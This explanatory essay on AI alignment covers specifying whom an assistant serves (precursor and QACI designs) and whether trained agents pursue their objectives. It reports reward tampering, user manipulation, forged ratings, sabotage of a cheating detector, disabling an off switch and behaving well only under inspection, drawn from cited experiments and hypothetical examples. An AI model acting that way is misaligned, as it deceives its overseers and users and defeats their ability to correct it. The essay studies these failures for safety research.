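where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Suppose only one random policy in $2^{20}$ would produce careful letters as well as Alice does, while one in $2^{5}$ would produce letters as long as hers. Her behaviour then favours "she wants careful letters" by a factor of $2^{15}$. If that goal takes 12 more bits to describe than "she wants long letters", it is still $2^{3}$, or eight, times as likely.

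The AI models the person as a computation and infers her preferences from that computation. Because it doesn't learn from ratings, it gains nothing by using her account to enter a rating of "10". It is also unlikely to mistake the account itself for an agent with its own goals.

But the definition of a precursor may leave out the person the designers care about. Suppose Alice bought her assistant from a company that runs the same code for a million customers. The code would have run without her, so she isn't a precursor. The engineers who wrote it are, and perhaps the executive who approved the budget and a technician who could have cut the power are too. The designers could narrow the definition to cover only the intended users, but they would then be deciding by hand whom the AI serves. The classification step also needs a good model of what makes something human, which is much of what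 the design was supposed to find.

The calculation cannot be done exactly, because no program can compute $K(U)$ for every $U$. A real system would need approximations, which could produce false matches of their own. Combining the preferences of people alive now might also prevent later moral development unless those preferences allowed for it. Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the underlying theory is its *monotonicity principle*, which roughly prevents an agent from treating the running of a computation as bad in itself. People do seem to have preferences of this kind, such as wanting a painful experience not to occur. Every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

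### Starting from a file

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, starts from a particular piece of data rather than a definition of a human or an agent. Suppose that before anyone switches on the AI, Alice receives a file containing a question, spends a day answering it and saves her answer in another file. The AI's goal depends on the answer she would have saved if the first file had contained a different question.

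For each world that might be the real one, the AI finds the question $q$, replaces it with a new question $q'$ and leaves everything else as it was. It then works out how the day would have gone and reads the new answer $a'$:

$$(\text{everything else},\, q) \;\longrightarrow\; (\text{everything else},\, q') \;\longrightarrow\; a'$$

If $q'$ asks which of two plans is better, $a'$ is Alice's considered reply. The AI doesn't need a description of Alice, because she is defined as whatever turned the question into the answer.

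*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function called a *carver* to separate the data from the rest of the world. The carver must be able to extract data from other worlds "in the same way" and put different data back. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. Leake explains the reasoning behind it in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series.

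Both files exist before the AI starts, so it can't improve its score by sending messages from Alice's account or persuading her today. A file is also easier to specify exactly than a person. If the question includes 1,000 random bits, the probability that the same bits appear by chance at any given place is $2^{-1000}$.

Copies are a more serious problem than accidents. The same question may be on Alice's laptop, in a backup and on a mail server. If the AI replaces the question only in the backup, the imagined Alice still reads the original and gives her original answer, whatever the AI wanted to ask.

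A less obvious failure is that a function could contain the 1,000 bits in its own code and print them without examining the world. It would "find" the question in every world, real or not. A preference for short functions helps. If describing the file's location takes 300 bits, a function that reads the file is at least 700 bits shorter than one that contains the data, so its prior is at least $2^{700}$ times as large. The same preference does little to separate the laptop from the backup, since both locations may take about as many bits to describe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that a carving will return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds. The hope is that the question and answer carvings work together often enough to outweigh the noise.

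Simulating Alice's day in every candidate world is far beyond any real computer, so this design also depends on approximations. The procedure also defers to whoever was at the keyboard, so the AI will consult a colleague if he answered the question while Alice was at lunch. Even if Alice answered it herself, the AI will keep consulting her as she was that day, with the views she held then, such as her view of paper invoices.

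### Looking inside a language model

If the assistant is a language model, developers can also look for a representation of Alice in its internal activity. One tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates some fact from that activity. Suppose a probe can detect that the user is a tired accountant. This would show that the model has information about whoever wrote the text, but not that it represents Alice separately from her text or her account, because all three occur together in ordinary use.

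Experimenters would need cases in which they come apart, such as these.

| Case | In Alice's style | From her account | From Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes as usual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She pastes in a client's letter | No | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague uses her account | No | Yes | No |
| She writes from a borrowed phone | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant forges a message in her style | Yes | Yes | No |

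If a probe's output followed the last column in new cases, that would be evidence that the model represents Alice separately, provided the conversation contained enough clues to tell who was writing. Experimenters would also have to alter the activity the probe reads and see whether the assistant's behaviour changed, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

If designers found such a representation, a specification of Alice would have something to match, and a reward based on the assistant's beliefs could then refer to her instead of her account. Finding it would not show that training had already tied the assistant's objective to her. A model that represents Alice and her account separately can form both the person hypothesis and the account hypothesis, and ordinary ratings fit both equally well.

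## Whether trained agents pursue the objective on paper

Even if designers could find Alice in their assistant's world model and write an objective that refers to her correctly, they would still need an assistant that pursues that objective. Most proofs about these designs concern an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, but developers of modern AI don't build such an agent directly. They run a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well. The finished network may pursue the objective, a different goal that correlated with it during training, or no single goal at all.

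### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues named the two parts of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and *inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective. Everitt and colleagues state that their work on reward tampering deals only with outer alignment.

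Suppose designers train the assistant with a copy of Alice's morning judgement, which scores persuasion at 2. If good work always pleased Alice during training, a network that learned to do good work and one that learned to please her would have scored the same. The second will persuade her as soon as that becomes the easier way to please her, although the objective gives it no incentive to. A mismatch between the objective and what a network learned can also help. An assistant rewarded based on the messages in Alice's account has an incentive to forge them, but if it never got into the account during training, it may have learned only to deal with her correspondence.

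The proofs by Everitt and colleagues also assume an agent that keeps learning while it acts in the world, whereas developers often collect data and train in separate phases. The researchers expect many of their results to carry over to that setup in some form, but leave the details to later work.

### How four algorithms respond to an overseer

Even without neural networks, the choice of learning algorithm can determine how an agent responds to interference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, as when a supervisor overrides a robot. They added a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the Markov decision process, which gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent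 an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

Three of the four algorithms they compared estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; R + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

The algorithms differ in the next action $a'$ they put into this formula. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, even if the overseer would never allow it. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action actually taken after any modification. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy instead of using the formula, and favours those that earn the most reward.

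Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified their actions, provided they keep trying every action in every state. The evolution strategy's objective favours the policy that is best given the modifications. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but not for modifications to the present action, and in some environments it has no stable solution.

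The test used a small environment where the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality and can exploit a flaw in the reward function. In simulation, the agent earns 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it earns 2 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the setting it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

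| Algorithm | Chosen setting | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
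| Honest agent, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well under inspection and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, since they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

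These differences resemble the one between change-ignoring and change-considering agents. In a grid world with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An agent that doesn't plan for interference accepts it whether it comes from a supervisor or from whisky. To get both cases right, designers have to choose which kinds of interference the algorithm treats as modified actions and which as ordinary events in the world.

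Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally change-considering, and Q-learning naturally change-ignoring. Language models usually learn from the total score of a whole answer or task, which presumably puts them closest to the evolution strategy, the least convenient of the four for an overseer. However, the convergence proofs cover only small tables of values, not neural networks.

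### The same feedback, different behaviour

In the decoupled approval experiments, the Q-learning version usually settled on tampering when it lacked the correction for how often it asked about each action, though it received the same feedback as the corrected version. Uesato and colleagues call the cause *confounding*, because the agent's changing policy linked its actions to its questions. The uncorrected version often learned the right behaviour if the good action began 1 point ahead in its estimates. The problem was milder in the 3D Unlock Door task, where the agent tampered in 19 percent of episodes without the correction and 12 percent with it.

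They conclude that an algorithm's reward alone is not enough to determine what the algorithm optimizes. Real systems often complicate this further by using several training signals at once or having one learning process adjust another. They therefore derived their guarantees from the update rule, without assuming that the agent has a utility function. They also leave open whether an agent might tamper after deployment if safeguards had made tampering impossible only during training.

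### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that arguments about tampering often treat reward as something a trained agent wants, when its actual role is to change the agent. After a reward, the training algorithm makes the kinds of action that led to it more likely in similar situations.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing images of trash when the button is pressed, so training strengthens whatever helps it find trash and pick it up. Later the robot works out that pressing the button changes it in this way. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, since training has never reinforced thoughts about doing so. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and collect less trash,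 which is a bad outcome by its present goals.

Turner argues that training selects for everything that accompanied high reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that seek reward, the goal, or red things. He also rejects appeals to theorems about convergence to the best policy. These theorems require the agent to try everything, and he notes that under the same requirement, a person's learning process would eventually send them across the world to take cocaine.

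Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Such an assistant would rather leave Alice's letters unanswered and receive a 10 than answer them all and receive nothing. He expects trained agents to care about reward only secondarily, if at all, and advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and instead study what training builds inside the agent.

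Later evidence supports the point about exploration. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined language models that had to decide when to abandon a familiar action. Reinforcement learning moved them towards the best policy, so they switched more often where switching increased their reward and less often where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the text the models had first learned from, the models failed to discover it during reinforcement learning and switched even less often. Similarly, an assistant that never tries forging a message never receives the reward that would teach it to forge.

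Turner's account gives less reason to expect that an agent would accept correction. His robot leaves the button alone because it wants its later self to keep the same goals, which is how a change-considering agent reasons. Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote to the essay that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it doesn't endorse. Alice's assistant might then forge her ratings even if it didn't care about high ratings, as long as it cared about some present habit that her honest ratings would train away.

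### Which agents the objection covers

Turner now defends a narrower claim than his title suggests. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it predict the effects of its actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites a reply in which the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent designed to search through possible plans and take the one with the highest predicted reward.

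Most of the agents in the proofs about tampering are planners of this kind, so Turner's objection is weaker against the proofs than against the assumption that today's language models resemble those agents.

The objection also affects some designs more than others. A planner uses a counterfactual reward function to compare futures, and the function may have little effect on a network that doesn't compare them. Decoupled approval's guarantee is about which actions each update reinforces, and it holds whether or not the agent wants reward. MONA also changes what training reinforces, by giving an early step no credit for a later payoff. If training builds habits, as Turner believes, controlling what it reinforces is still worthwhile.

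Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. His trash-collecting robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, so its other goals have time to form first. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he hadn't analysed such models. He has since said he finds reward optimization more likely than he did then, though he still predicts ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

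### Early evidence from language models

Two experiments from 2024, on models that developers have long since replaced, first showed tampering and manipulation emerging from the training of language models.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task outside the series, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials.

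Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. As Turner would expect, the model rarely rewrote its reward when it had the chance. But no earlier task had rewarded it for doing this, so the few times it did must have come from generalizing other kinds of cheating.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a case closer to Alice's assistant. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate users into approving. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else well. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during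 training sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

The users were language models, so the experiment can't show how readily real people would be persuaded. It does show that ordinary training on approval can produce persuasion, even if no one builds a planner that aims to raise its ratings.

### Evidence from newer models

By 2025, models were interfering with scoring programs much more often, at least on some tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a program and instead tampered with the timer so that the scorer recorded a fast result. METR later asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time, so ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't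 explain the cheating. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how its scorer worked.

According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems usually found hacks by trying things at random, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose a hack on purpose, sometimes one with several steps.

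*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment on inner alignment. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways that training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 percent of the time.

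The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the scoring programs were just as easy to fool. This resembles the missing-correction result on a much larger scale, and nobody would have predicted it from a diagram of the objective.

Reward can have side effects that don't look like an agent pursuing reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI linked the habit to a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Turner's account fits this case well, because the reward model's quirks became habits and nothing suggests that ChatGPT mentioned goblins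 to get a higher score.

### What the cheating reveals about motives

Cheating alone is weak evidence about which objective a model pursues. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out that a model may game a task even if no flaw in its training reward taught it to. Training on documents about reward hacking can cause this. Some people also speculate that well-designed training makes models so persistent that they cheat when honest attempts fail. If so, fixing the reward function would not remove the cause.

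A commenter on Turner's follow-up post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), proposes a position between the two sides. In this view, models like o3 aim to "solve the task", but what they treat as a solution is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, and can include tampering with the code that tests their work. Such a model isn't a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since it might stop pursuing a reward unrelated to any task.

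In Alice's case, this is close to the mistake of confusing her with her email account. If "a successful day" means "a day with a 10 recorded for it", the assistant will forge the 10 even if it doesn't value reward. There is now strong evidence that models will tamper with a scorer to complete a task, but still only weak evidence that they value reward for its own sake, partly because both motives usually lead to the same actions. To tell the motives apart, testers would have to make a model choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

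### Whether developers use these designs

No developer is publicly known to have trained a released system with any of these designs in full, but some common practices share a feature with them. Developers often train a reward model on people's ratings and then train a language model against it. Uesato and colleagues similarly describe current-reward-function optimization as fitting a model of the world and a model of the reward to past data, then optimizing the agent against only those two models. An agent that practises inside a simulation can't affect the reward model outside it. A chatbot is partly protected in the same way if its practice answers go only to a fixed reward model, because they never reach a person it could persuade. It loses that protection if the developer keeps updating the reward model with ratings from people who talk to the chatbot.

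Developers can also test for tampering and refuse to release a model that tampers. Uesato and colleagues consider this a simple option as long as the test works. They warn of a harder case in which the test catches tampering early in training and the agent later learns to evade it, so it looks to the developers as though the tampering has stopped.
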